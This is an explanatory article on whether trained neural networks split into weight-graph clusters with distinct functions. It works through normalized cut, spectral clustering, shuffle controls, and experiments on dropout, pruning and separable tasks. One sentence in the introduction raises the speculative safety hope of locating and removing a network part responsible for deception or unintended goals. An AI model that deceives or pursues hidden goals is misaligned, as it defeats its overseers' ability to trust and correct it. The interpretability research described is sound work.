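# Clusters in the Weights of Neural Networks, and Whether They Have Distinct Functions

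## How a neural network is turned into a graph and cut into clusters

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, called neurons, whose connections carry adjustable numbers. The network can be drawn as a graph, with a node for every neuron and a line for every connection. A standard algorithm can then cut the graph into clusters, which are groups of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. Studies from 2020 on found that trained networks often split into clusters more cleanly than randomized copies of the same networks. Whether the clusters also do different jobs is a separate and harder question, because the graph shows only the connections, not how the network responds to any particular image or sentence.

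### Neurons, layers and weights

In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as one neuron for each pixel of an image, and the last layer holds one neuron for each possible answer. Every neuron in between multiplies each value from the previous layer by the weight of the connection, adds the products and a constant of its own (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. This function is often the ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons in the same layer have no connections to each other. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights and biases slightly each time to reduce the error, without anyone assigning a role to any neuron.

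Most of the larger image studies used convolutional networks, which work with channels instead of single neurons. A channel is a map of how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. To compute a new channel, the network slides a separate small grid of weights, called a kernel slice, over each channel in the previous layer and adds up the results. Each pair of incoming and outgoing channels therefore has its own slice.

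This research often uses two training techniques, pruning and dropout. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, during or after training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, which reduces overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit its training examples at the expense of new ones. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), the central study of the subject, pruned many of its networks until 90 percent of the weights were zero. One reason was that pressure to keep the number of connections small is a plausible cause of modular structure in living things.

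A network with separate parts for separate jobs would be easier to understand, because one could study each part by itself and then combine the findings. The same group gives this as a main motive for the work. Neuroscience offers a rough precedent: researchers located language and memory in particular regions of the brain long before they could explain how those regions work. A more speculative hope in AI safety is that if an identifiable part of a network were responsible for deception or for pursuing unintended goals, developers could set that part's weights to zero and retrain the rest to recover the useful abilities. All of this depends on whether the parts found in the wiring are the parts that do the jobs. The word "modularity" tends to blur this distinction, and Sun and Guyon (2023) observe in *Modularity in Deep Learning* that it has no universally agreed definition. "Cluster" is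 safer because it means only a group of neurons that a clustering algorithm returns, and implies nothing about their function.

### The weight graph

For a multilayer perceptron, Filan and colleagues make one node for each neuron, including the input pixels and the output neurons. Edges connect neurons in adjacent layers, and each edge weight is the absolute value of the network weight between the two neurons. The edges have no direction, and the graph omits biases and any neuron whose connections have all been pruned. The resulting weight graph can be written as an adjacency matrix A, where the entry A_ij is the edge weight between neurons i and j, or zero if they share no edge.

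For a convolutional network, the nodes are channels. The weight of the edge between two channels is the L1 norm of the kernel slice that links them, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For example, a three-by-three slice with four entries of 0.5, three of −0.5 and two zeros gives an edge weight of 3.5. Filan and colleagues also tried the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and got similar results. They left out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

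Many convolutional networks also apply batch normalization between layers, which divides each channel by its typical spread and multiplies it by a learned factor. This makes the raw weights misleading, because batch normalization scales their effect up or down. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) correct for this by multiplying the weights by γ/√(σ² + ε), where γ is the learned factor, σ is the running standard deviation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

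One can build the weight graph from a file of weights, without any data and without running the network, so the method takes little compute but leaves out a lot of information. The graph also does not distinguish excitatory connections from inhibitory ones, and its edges depend on how each neuron is scaled. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights changes the graph's edges but not the network's outputs. Filan and colleagues rescale each neuron to a standard size when they train networks to be clusterable, so that the resulting clusters are meaningful, but the ordinary measurement does not include this step.

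### Normalized cut

Judging how good a division of the graph is requires a score. The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges. The volume of a group of neurons X, written vol(X), is the sum of their degrees. W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges connecting neurons in X to neurons outside it.

The obvious score would be the total weight that a division cuts through. Unfortunately the cheapest cut of that kind often just snips a single weakly attached node off the graph. For the purpose of dividing images into regions, Shi and Malik, in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, proposed a remedy in 2000: measure what leaves a group as a fraction of everything attached to the group. For a division into k clusters X_1 to X_k, the normalized cut, or n-cut, is

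n-cut = W(X_1, rest)/vol(X_1) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k).

A low value means clean separation. The value is zero when no edge runs between clusters, and it reaches k when every edge does.

A network of four neurons, with inputs a and b and outputs c and d, can illustrate the score. The connections a–c and b–d have weight 3, and the connections a–d and b–c have weight 1. Every neuron then has degree 4, and the whole graph has volume 16.

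| Division | Weight cut | Volumes | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 2 | 8 and 8 | 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5 |
| {a} and {b, c, d} | 4 | 4 and 12 | 4/4 + 4/12 ≈ 1.33 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 6 | 8 and 8 | 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5 |
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 8 | 8 and 8 | 8/8 + 8/8 = 2 |

The best division cuts neither of the two strong connections. The worst is the division by layer, as in any layered network, because neurons in the same layer share no edges, so a cluster that stays inside one layer has no internal weight. A cluster with a low n-cut therefore has to span several layers. For this reason, Hod and colleagues split each cluster by layer before testing what it does, and call the pieces subclusters.

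Adding a third output, e, with a single connection of weight 0.5 to a, shows the effect of normalizing. The smallest plain cut now separates e from everything else, with a weight of 0.5. Its n-cut is high, about 1.03, because e's only connection leaves the group. Grouping e with a and c gives a lower n-cut of 2/9 + 2/8, or about 0.47.

N-cut can also be interpreted as a probability, as Filan and colleagues show in an appendix. Suppose we cut each edge in the middle, leaving a stub on each of its two neurons, and give both stubs the full weight of the edge. We then pick one of the k clusters uniformly at random, and pick a stub in that cluster with probability proportional to its weight. The probability that the stub's edge leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by k. In the example this is 0.5/2, or one in four, which matches the 1 of 4 units of weight that each neuron sends across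 the boundary.

This reading is the easiest way to make sense of the n-cuts reported in the literature. Filan and colleagues use 12 clusters in their main experiments, so their n-cuts can range from 0 to 12. If neurons were assigned at random to 12 equal clusters, about eleven twelfths of the edge weight would leave its cluster, giving an n-cut near 11. Their untrained perceptrons score between 10.2 and 10.4. A trained perceptron fairly typically has an n-cut of 9, which still means that three quarters of the edge weight leaves its cluster. "Clusterable" is therefore a comparative term in this field, and a network described this way may be far from divided into separate parts.

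Some papers halve the n-cut, which matters when comparing their values. Shi and Malik's original definition has no factor of one half, and neither does that of Filan and colleagues. Hod and colleagues include the factor, following the formula in von Luxburg's widely used *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007). The halved formula gives 0.25 for the best division of the four neurons. The tutorial is not quite consistent, because it also describes the two-cluster n-cut using a random walk that moves from node to node and favors heavy edges. In that description, the n-cut is the chance of stepping from the first cluster into the second plus the chance of stepping from the second into the first. In the example, that sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, the value without the half.

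### Finding the clusters

One can try every division of four neurons, but the perceptrons of Filan and colleagues have 1,818 neurons before pruning (784 input pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 10 outputs). The number of ways to divide them into just two groups has more than 500 digits. Minimizing the n-cut is also NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the graph grows, and one is unlikely to be found. Shi and Malik include Christos Papadimitriou's proof that the problem is NP-hard even for graphs laid out on a grid. Researchers therefore use spectral clustering, which replaces the problem with an easier one from linear algebra.

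The central object is the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where D is a matrix with the neurons' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing each row of L by the degree of its neuron gives the normalized Laplacian, L_norm = D⁻¹L. If every neuron is assigned a number, applying L_norm replaces each neuron's number with that number minus the weighted average of its neighbors' numbers.

An eigenvector of L_norm assigns a number to each neuron such that this operation only multiplies all the numbers by the same factor, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is small, each neuron therefore has nearly the same number as its strongly connected neighbors. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors for the four neurons are as follows.

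| Eigenvalue | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

One can check the second row by hand. The neighbors of a are c, with number 1 and weight 3, and d, with number −1 and weight 1. Their weighted average is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is 0.5 times the number that a started with. The signs in this row put a with c and b with d, which is the best division in the first table. (The eigenvalue of zero is always present and carries no information in a connected graph, since equal numbers everywhere satisfy the condition trivially. If the graph falls into several disconnected pieces, there is one zero eigenvalue for each piece.)

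The full procedure, in the version that Filan and colleagues took from Shi and Malik by way of von Luxburg's tutorial, goes like this:

1. Choose the number of clusters, k, and compute the first k eigenvectors of L_norm, meaning those with the k smallest eigenvalues.
2. Write the eigenvectors side by side as columns. Each neuron now has a row of k numbers, and one treats these as its coordinates in a k-dimensional space.
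3. Group the points with k-means, a standard method that places k centers, assigns each point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.
4. Put two neurons in the same cluster if their points ended up in the same group.

For the four neurons with k = 2, the coordinates come from the first two rows of the table. Neurons a and c both land on the point (1, 1), and b and d both land on (1, −1), so k-means puts each pair in its own cluster. In a real network the points are more spread out, and the result can depend on where the cluster centers start. Filan and colleagues usually ran k-means from 10 random starts, but they used 100 for large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in many classes, because the clustering of those networks was less stable.

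### Why the answer is only approximate

The link between eigenvectors and cuts is exact except for one step. Suppose we want two clusters, and we assign a number f_i to each neuron i. Each edge contributes its weight times the squared difference between the numbers at its ends. We divide the sum of these contributions by the sum of d_i f_i² over all neurons, where d_i is the degree of neuron i. This ratio equals the n-cut of the division if f_i has one positive value throughout the first cluster and one negative value throughout the second, with both values set by the clusters' volumes. In the example, the values are 1 and −1. The two weak edges contribute 4 each and the strong edges contribute 0, so the ratio is 8/16, or 0.5.

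Finding the best two-valued assignment is the NP-hard problem. Spectral clustering instead allows any numbers whose degree-weighted sum is zero, a condition that rules out the trivial answer of equal numbers everywhere. The second eigenvector then minimizes the ratio, and the minimum is the second eigenvalue. Because the relaxed problem still allows every two-valued assignment, no division into two can have an n-cut below that eigenvalue. In the four-neuron case, the relaxed solution happens to have only two values, so 0.5 is certainly the minimum n-cut. Usually the eigenvector has many values, and k-means has to round them into clusters, with some loss.

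Von Luxburg warns that there is "no guarantee whatsoever" on the quality of the spectral method's solution. Her example is the "cockroach graph", a ladder with some of its rungs missing. The best cut severs two edges across the ladder, but the spectral method cuts lengthwise through all the remaining rungs, so its result gets worse relative to the best cut as the ladder gets longer. The proof concerns a related method that measures clusters by their number of nodes rather than their volume, so it does not carry over directly to n-cut. Her warning is also too broad. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) cautions students that her tutorial's claims about approximation guarantees are incorrect. The Cheeger inequalities, which Filan and colleagues use for a different purpose, relate the second eigenvalue to how easily a graph divides in two, and later work extended them to more clusters.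 These bounds are compatible with the ladder example because they limit how bad a cut can be for a given eigenvalue but don't guarantee that it is within a fixed factor of the best one.

The n-cut published for a network is that of the clustering the algorithm returned, and a better clustering may exist. A low n-cut therefore proves that the network has a clean division, but a high n-cut doesn't rule one out, because the algorithm may have failed to find it.

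A low n-cut can also be uninformative, because the algorithm can get a value near zero by separating a handful of neurons that are disconnected from the rest of the network. Filan and colleagues occasionally saw this in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, and they retrained those networks because the score did not reflect most of the neurons. Their results also depended somewhat on k, the number of clusters. For pruned perceptrons, the results were similar with 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters but disappeared with 2.

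### Absolute and relative clusterability

Absolute clusterability is how low the n-cut is. The natural baseline for judging it is a set of untrained networks of the same design, whose weights are still random. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the preprint that Filan and colleagues' paper replaced, points out that multiplying all the weights in a graph by the same factor leaves the n-cut unchanged, so overall growth of the weights during training cannot distort this comparison.

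Pruning can also distort the n-cut by making the weights much more uneven. Uneven weights make a graph easier to cut, because the cut can pass through the weak edges. When Filan and colleagues trained and pruned perceptrons on images of pure noise with random labels, the n-cut still fell from about 10.3 to 9.3, even though the networks failed to learn the labels. That drop is unlikely to come from structure in the task.

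Relative clusterability removes this effect by comparing the network with shuffled copies of itself. Each copy has the same weights in each layer as the trained network, including the zeros, but in a random arrangement. For perceptrons, Filan and colleagues shuffle the entries of each weight matrix and then build the graph. For convolutional networks, they build the graph first and then shuffle the edges between channels. They make 50 copies (100 for the ImageNet networks), cluster each one, and compare its n-cut with the trained network's. The p-value estimates how often a shuffled copy would have an n-cut at least as low, and is about 0.02 for a network that is more clusterable than all 50 of its copies. The Z-score is the number of standard deviations between the network's n-cut and the copies' average. The networks trained on noise had n-cuts almost identical to those of their shuffled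 copies, so they had gained absolute but not relative clusterability.

Shuffling the four-neuron network's weights, two of 3 and two of 1, can arrange them among the four connections in six ways. In two of these, the strong weights share no neuron, as in the original, and the best n-cut is 0.5. In the other four, one neuron has both strong weights, and the best n-cut rises to about 1.07. The original's n-cut is lower than the average of 0.88 across all six arrangements, but a third of them do equally well, so the result is unremarkable. But in a layer with tens of thousands of weights, shuffling alone is very unlikely to produce a clean division. In four of the six arrangements, shuffling also changes the neurons' degrees along with the pattern of connections, which bears on how fair the control is.

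### An earlier method and three views

Before Filan and colleagues, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) looked for groups of neurons in trained weights in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (published in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2018). Because neurons in the same layer never connect to each other, they considered the usual search for densely connected groups unsuitable. They instead grouped the neurons of each layer by similarity of connections, so that two neurons belong together if they link to the same neurons in the layers before and after. Their method keeps only connections above a threshold, then alternates between estimating each neuron's group and each group's pattern of connections. As a test, they merged the data of three unrelated small networks, trained one network on the mixture, and recovered the three parts. They also found that networks with clearer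 groups tended to make smaller errors on new data, with correlations as strong as −0.72 in some settings. The relation vanished when the inputs depended strongly on one another, and it was practically absent (−0.03) in real data on Japanese municipalities. Watanabe and colleagues did not compare their networks with untrained or shuffled ones, as Filan and colleagues note, so their results do not show how much of the grouping came from training.

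Later studies have led to three views of the clusters. One is that training creates them, by arranging the weights so that the network divides more cleanly than the sizes of the weights alone would explain. A more ambitious view is that the clusters have distinct functions, so that dividing the weight graph also divides the task, at least roughly. Skeptics reply that one can learn little about the function of neurons from their wiring, and that a network may divide neatly into clusters while every function depends on neurons in several of them.

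## The view that training creates clusters

The main evidence that training creates clusters comes from experiments by Filan and colleagues, who found relative clusterability in many of their perceptrons and in six large networks that other researchers had trained.

### Perceptrons trained on small images

The main experiments used MNIST, which contains 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing in the same format. Each perceptron had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. It trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data), then for 20 more while pruning raised the share of zero weights from 50 to 90 percent. Filan and colleagues trained five networks in each condition and measured each network just before pruning and again at the end, both times with 12 clusters and 50 shuffled copies. In the dropout condition, each neuron had a 50 percent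 chance of being off at any training step.

| Images | Dropout | Pruning | N-cut | Mean of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | no | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| MNIST | yes | no | 9.97 | 10.30 |
| MNIST | no | yes | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| MNIST | yes | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | no | 9.88 | 10.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | no | 9.70 | 10.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | yes | 8.69 | 9.03 |
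| Fashion-MNIST | yes | yes | 8.11 | 9.13 |

In every row, all five networks had lower n-cuts than all 50 of their copies. The averages are also below the range of 10.2 to 10.4 for untrained networks, so these networks gained both absolute and relative clusterability.

The size of the effect varies. In the first row, about 84 percent of the edge weight leaves its cluster, against 85 percent in the shuffled copies. With dropout and pruning on the same images, the figures are 70 and 77 percent. That gap is about 23 times the typical standard deviation among the copies, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Even so, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

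Pruning also lowers the n-cut of the shuffled copies, but it widens the gap between them and the trained network. With dropout, the gap grows from 0.33 to 0.90 on MNIST and from 0.35 to 1.02 on Fashion-MNIST, and without dropout it roughly doubles. The unevenness of pruned weights therefore explains only part of the drop in n-cut.

The 2020 preprint had reached similar results with 4 clusters, 320 shuffled copies and ten networks per condition. After pruning, all ten Fashion-MNIST networks and seven of the ten MNIST networks had lower n-cuts than every shuffled copy, as did all twenty networks trained with dropout. The preprint also covered CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that the group shrank and converted to gray. On these images, only one of ten networks passed the shuffle test without dropout, compared with nine of ten with it. Perceptrons are poor at this task (they got about 42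 percent of the test images right), so the failures may have more to do with the networks than with photographs. In the 2021 experiments, many networks trained with penalties on large weights also failed the shuffle test.

### Networks trained on ImageNet

Small perceptrons are very different from the networks that people use, so Filan and colleagues downloaded the weights of six well-known convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and ran the same test on them, with 100 shuffled copies of each.

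| Network | N-cut | Mean of shuffled copies | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 0.01 |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 0.01 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 0.02 |

With 100 copies, the p-value cannot fall below 1/101, or about 0.01. Five networks reached that minimum, meaning none of their copies had an n-cut as low. Inception-V3's p-value of 0.02 means that one of its copies did. Nobody had trained these networks with clusters in mind, and pruning is not standard for them, so this is the best evidence that relative clusterability arises in ordinary training.

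However, the differences are small. The n-cut is 4 to 7 percent below the shuffled mean for the two VGG networks and ResNet-18, and only about 1 percent below it for the other three. ResNet-50 passes so clearly because its shuffled copies have almost identical n-cuts, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. Inception-V3's low absolute n-cut probably comes from its design, which already divides layers into parallel branches, and its shuffled copies have nearly the same value. The test also included only one trained network of each kind, so it cannot show how much the result varies between training runs.

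Filan and colleagues also trained a medium-sized network, a version of VGG-16, on CIFAR-10. With dropout and pruning, the five networks they trained had an average n-cut of 6.34, against 7.98 for the shuffled copies, and each network had a lower n-cut than all of its copies. That gap is much larger than any in the ImageNet table, but networks trained in most other ways failed the test.

### Learning or just updating the weights

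Training updates the weights thousands of times, and these updates might create clusters as a side effect, whatever the network learns. Alternatively, clusters might appear only when the network succeeds at its task. Filan and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities using their perceptrons trained on noise, which had nothing to learn except the random labels.

The perceptrons trained on 60,000 noise images never did better than guessing, and their n-cuts fell only once pruning began. Even then, none of the 20 networks, ten trained with dropout and ten without, was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. Extending the first phase of training from 20 epochs to 1,000 made no difference.

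The group then made memorization possible by cutting the set to 3,000 images, presenting them in a fixed order, and training for 100 epochs before pruning and 100 during it. All ten networks without dropout learned every label. Their average n-cut after pruning was 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffled copies, and each network had a lower n-cut than all of its copies. They were about as clusterable as the networks trained on real digits and clothes. Of the ten networks with dropout, only some memorized the labels, and six passed the test.

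The number of updates cannot explain the contrast. At 128 images per update, the networks that memorized 3,000 images took about 4,800 updates, while those that failed on 60,000 images took almost 19,000. Success at the task is the most plausible cause of the clusters, although the data sets also differ in size and order.

An earlier version of these experiments, in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, gave less clear results. One of the ten networks trained for 1,000 epochs without dropout, and three of the ten trained with it, had lower n-cuts than all their copies despite learning nothing. The memorizing networks were also no more clusterable than untrained ones until pruning began. With 12 clusters instead of 4, the exceptions disappeared, and the memorizing networks' n-cut showed a small drop before pruning, to 10.09, just below the untrained range. The main contrast holds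 in both versions, but the details depend on the number of clusters.

This result makes it harder to argue that clusters correspond to parts of a task. A network trained on random labels has to memorize 3,000 unrelated facts, a task with no parts, yet it becomes about as clusterable as a network that learns to recognize shoes and shirts. Learning seems to be enough to create clusters, even when the task has no structure for them to reflect.

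*Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (de Jong, Meigel and Rulands, 2025) offers a theory of how this might happen. It defines a neuron's connectivity as the share of its layer's incoming weight that it receives, multiplied by the share of outgoing weight that it sends. During training, weights into and out of the same neuron reinforce each other. The connectivity of a neuron that starts slightly better connected than its neighbors therefore grows faster, and because the shares in a layer add up to one, the other neurons' shares shrink. Each layer separates into strongly and weakly connected neurons. The strongly connected neurons in adjacent layers connect to each other, forming a channel of heavy connections from input to output.

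De Jong, Meigel and Rulands found such channels in networks trained on four data sets (artificial data, handwritten digits, wine quality and house prices). After they removed all weights smaller than the average, tracing connections back from the output reached fewer neurons than it did before training. Networks with less than 20 percent accuracy did not show this difference, which agrees with the results on random labels. The claim that the channels are independent of the training data should therefore be read as covering many kinds of data, but only data that the network learns. Some networks with widely spread initial weights also reached high accuracy without forming channels, so channels are not necessary for learning. A channel also differs from a division into 12 clusters, because it is a single well-connected core. De Jong and colleagues did not measure n-cut, so their theory explains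 why training makes weights uneven in an organized way, but gives only a hint of why networks divide into several groups.

### Tasks with separable parts

Filan and colleagues hypothesized, more specifically, that clusters form because different parts of the network compute different things independently. If so, a task that consists of separate subtasks should produce more clusterable networks.

They tested this by squeezing two images side by side into the space of one. In the "same" version, both halves belong to the same class, and the network has to identify it. In the "different" version, the two classes are chosen at random, and the correct answer is the last digit of their sum, so a 7 and an 8 give 5. In the second version, it would make sense for the network to process each half separately and combine the results at the end.

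In a second task, which didn't use images, the network received two numbers, x and y, and had to compute 512 polynomials at once. Each polynomial was the sum of a different subset of the nine products of 1, x or x² with 1, y or y². Each product apart from the constant appears in 256 of the polynomials, so an efficient network could compute the products somewhat independently and add them up in the last layer. The table gives the results for pruned perceptrons without dropout.

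| Task | N-cut | Mean of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST halves, same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 |
| MNIST halves, different | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST halves, same | 8.45 | 8.80 | 4 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST halves, different | 8.64 | 9.05 | 5 of 5 |
| Polynomials | 8.01 | 9.30 | 5 of 5 |

The polynomial networks have the largest gap of any perceptrons in the study, except those trained with weight penalties on the same task or started with clustered weights. On MNIST, the gap for different halves is about six times the gap for matching halves, as the hypothesis predicts. On Fashion-MNIST, the prediction barely holds after pruning (0.41 against 0.35), and the networks with different halves are less clusterable in absolute terms. Some of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty, since a network can solve the task with matching halves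 by looking at only one half. Test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was about 94 percent for matching halves and 72 percent for different ones. A low n-cut also doesn't show whether the clusters follow the left and right halves of the image.

Convolutional networks tend to discard information about position, so for these the group stacked the two images in separate input channels instead. The effect nearly vanished. The "different" version gave somewhat lower n-cuts, but only one of five MNIST networks and three of five Fashion-MNIST networks passed the shuffle test before pruning, and none passed after pruning.

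The clearest failure came from mixing data sets. LINES is an artificial set of images, each labeled with the number of white vertical lines it contains. Networks trained on both LINES and MNIST were less clusterable than networks trained on LINES alone. If separate regions of a network handled separate kinds of input, the mixture should have produced more clusterable networks than either data set alone. Without dropout, the average n-cut was 7.36 for LINES, 8.88 for MNIST and 7.96 for the mixture. Giving the two kinds of image separate labels, with lines in classes 0 to 4 and digits in classes 5 to 9, raised the mixture's n-cut to 8.26. The order was the same with dropout.

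*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* had included mixtures that behaved as predicted. With 4 clusters and no dropout, networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 together had an average n-cut of 1.82, or 1.59 with separate labels, while networks trained on only one of the datasets averaged 2.00 and 2.06. Because LINES is so artificial, the results from photographs and digits may be a better guide. But all these comparisons use absolute n-cut, which also depends on how uneven the weights are, and training on a mixture could change the unevenness without creating specialized regions. The preprint said that no conclusion could be drawn, which seems right.

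Later work gives mixed support to the role of the task. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* reports that recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time, became more modular when trained on many cognitive tasks than when trained on one. The effect was greater when the tasks exceeded what the network could represent, and strongest when the network learned the tasks one after another. But in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained perceptrons on a task made of four independent functions, each with its own input and output, and found that ordinary training did not separate the functions. The early layers mixed the four inputs and later layers undid the mixing.

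These findings are compatible with the perceptron results because the two sets of results use different standards for clustering. Qian, Liang and Fiete looked for four nearly disconnected blocks of neurons, whereas a network can be more clustered than its shuffled copies even when most of its total weight is on connections between clusters. A separable task may encourage clusters, but on this evidence ordinary training does not produce the clean division that the task allows.

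### The analogy with evolution

Filan and colleagues pruned their networks because of an idea from biology, that a limit on connections may make living things modular. Connections take resources, because an organism has to build them, maintain them and supply them with energy. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this explanation by evolving small networks on a computer.

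The networks had an artificial retina of eight pixels and had to report whether a certain kind of pattern appeared on both its left and right halves. The experiment started with random networks, copied the better ones more often, with random mutations, and continued for 25,000 generations. One version selected only for correct answers. The other also selected for short connections, but applied this second criterion only a quarter of the time.

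Penalizing connections made the networks much more modular. The researchers measured modularity with Q, the number of connections inside groups minus the number expected in a random network. The median Q was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. When the researchers split each network into its two most modular parts, the left and right pixels fell into different parts in 56 percent of the trials with the penalty and in none of the others. The networks with the penalty also did better at the task, and when the question changed to whether either side had a pattern, they typically adapted in 3 generations instead of 65.

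To see why, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Perfect networks existed at nearly every level of modularity, so selection for correct answers alone did not favor modular ones. But nearly all the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular, so selecting for low cost as well pushed evolution toward modularity.

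Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length had a similar effect, which strengthens the analogy with pruning, because pruning limits that number too. Penalizing connections also increased modularity, though by less, in a task that could not be divided because it needed information from all eight pixels at once. So sparse networks tend to be modular to some degree whatever they compute, which is consistent with the clusters found in networks that memorized random labels.

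The analogy has limits. Evolution in these experiments could add and remove connections while searching for better networks, whereas pruning deletes the smallest weights of a network that has already learned its task. Relative clusterability also appears in perceptrons before pruning and in the ImageNet networks, so connection costs cannot fully explain it. An L1 penalty on the total size of the weights is the closest thing to a connection cost in ordinary training, yet it made the image perceptrons less clusterable than their shuffled copies.

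More recent work suggests that such penalties may organize a network in a way the weight graph does not capture. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained perceptrons on five related arithmetic tasks and switched off each weight in turn to see which tasks it affected. They scored how specialized the important weights were for single tasks. An L1 penalty raised the median score in the deepest hidden block of weights from 0.277 to 0.883, while the first block changed little. An L2 penalty, which grows with the squares of the weights and rarely brings them to zero, had a weaker effect. Shi and colleagues grouped weights by their effects on the tasks and did not cluster the weight graph, so their result supports the link between sparse connections and specialization but does not show that n-cut would detect this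 specialization.

### Why dropout was a surprise

Dropout increased relative clusterability more reliably than any other part of the perceptrons' ordinary training. On pruned MNIST networks, it tripled the gap between trained and shuffled n-cuts, from 0.30 to 0.90. The researchers had reason to expect the opposite, because dropout turns neurons off at random during training. This discourages the next layer from relying on only a few neurons, and spreading weight over many should make clusters less distinct.

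Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, independently made the same prediction and were also wrong. They analyzed 249 small perceptrons trained on MNIST with different amounts of dropout or weight penalties. They clustered neurons by how similarly they behaved, for instance whether they responded to the same images, rather than by the weight graph. Dropout affected how clearly the neurons separated into groups more than the weight penalties did. It increased the contrast between groups but hardly changed their number.

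Their explanation is that near-copies of a neuron make a network less vulnerable to losing it, so dropout produces groups of redundant neurons. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain the result of Filan and colleagues. This is plausible, since near-copies would have strong connections to the same neurons in neighboring layers, and spectral clustering would tend to group them together. Lange and colleagues add that this kind of modularity has little to do with what people usually mean by a module.

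Qian and colleagues offer a more favorable account, in which dropout is a form of noise. Suppose each neuron's activity h has random noise whose variance is proportional to |h|^α. To a first approximation, the noise adds to the network's error, for each connection with weight w, an amount proportional to

w² · |h|^α.

If α is 0, the noise is the same for active and inactive neurons, and the extra error is the sum of the squared weights. Mixing unrelated signals in the same neurons does not increase that sum, so training does not favor keeping them apart. If α is 2, strongly active neurons are noisier. A network that mixes irrelevant inputs and cancels them later then has a larger error, because the noise makes the cancellation inexact. Dropout belongs to the second case because it removes a neuron's whole activity, so the disturbance grows with h.

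In their experiments on four independent functions, noise with α equal to 1 or 2 separated the network into four blocks, as did a dropout rate of 5 percent. Noise with α equal to 0 did not. The effect also required nonlinear neurons and enough training data, and the amount of data needed grew exponentially with the number of independent functions.

The two accounts could both be true, for different tasks. When a task consists of independent parts, dropout can favor a network that keeps them separate. Recognizing a single digit has no obvious independent parts, and Lange, Rolnick and Kording observed the redundancy on the same images that Filan and colleagues used, so redundancy is the more likely explanation for the MNIST perceptrons. If so, training did create their clusters, but partly by duplicating neurons. A group of duplicates can be easy to cut out of the graph even if it has no function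 that the rest of the network lacks.

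## The view that the clusters do distinct jobs

To find out whether clusters have distinct jobs, researchers have to run the network and see how the neurons respond to images, or what goes wrong when those neurons are removed. On the optimistic view, such tests show that at least some clusters are functionally specialized. Casper, Hod and colleagues make a strong version of this claim in a 2022 workshop paper, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They write that image classifiers up to the size of those trained on ImageNet "are often highly clusterable and locally specialized". Their evidence comes from lesions, which remove a group of neurons, and from feature visualization, which searches for an image that activates the group strongly.

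### Lesions in a single network

Neurologists learned much of what they know about parts of the brain from patients who had lost those parts. In their 2020 preprint, Filan and colleagues applied the same approach to a perceptron trained on Fashion-MNIST, whose neurons they had divided into 10 clusters. They lesioned one subcluster at a time by setting the weights into and out of its neurons to zero, then measured how much accuracy the network lost.

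Almost any lesion does some harm, and larger lesions usually do more, so a drop in accuracy is not enough to show that a subcluster matters. The researchers therefore counted a subcluster as important only if it met three criteria. It had to contain more than a token share of its layer's neurons. Removing it had to reduce accuracy enough to matter in practice. The reduction also had to be larger than removing a random group of the same size from the same layer would usually cause. Only the last criterion tests the clustering, because it compares the neurons the algorithm grouped together with neurons picked at random.

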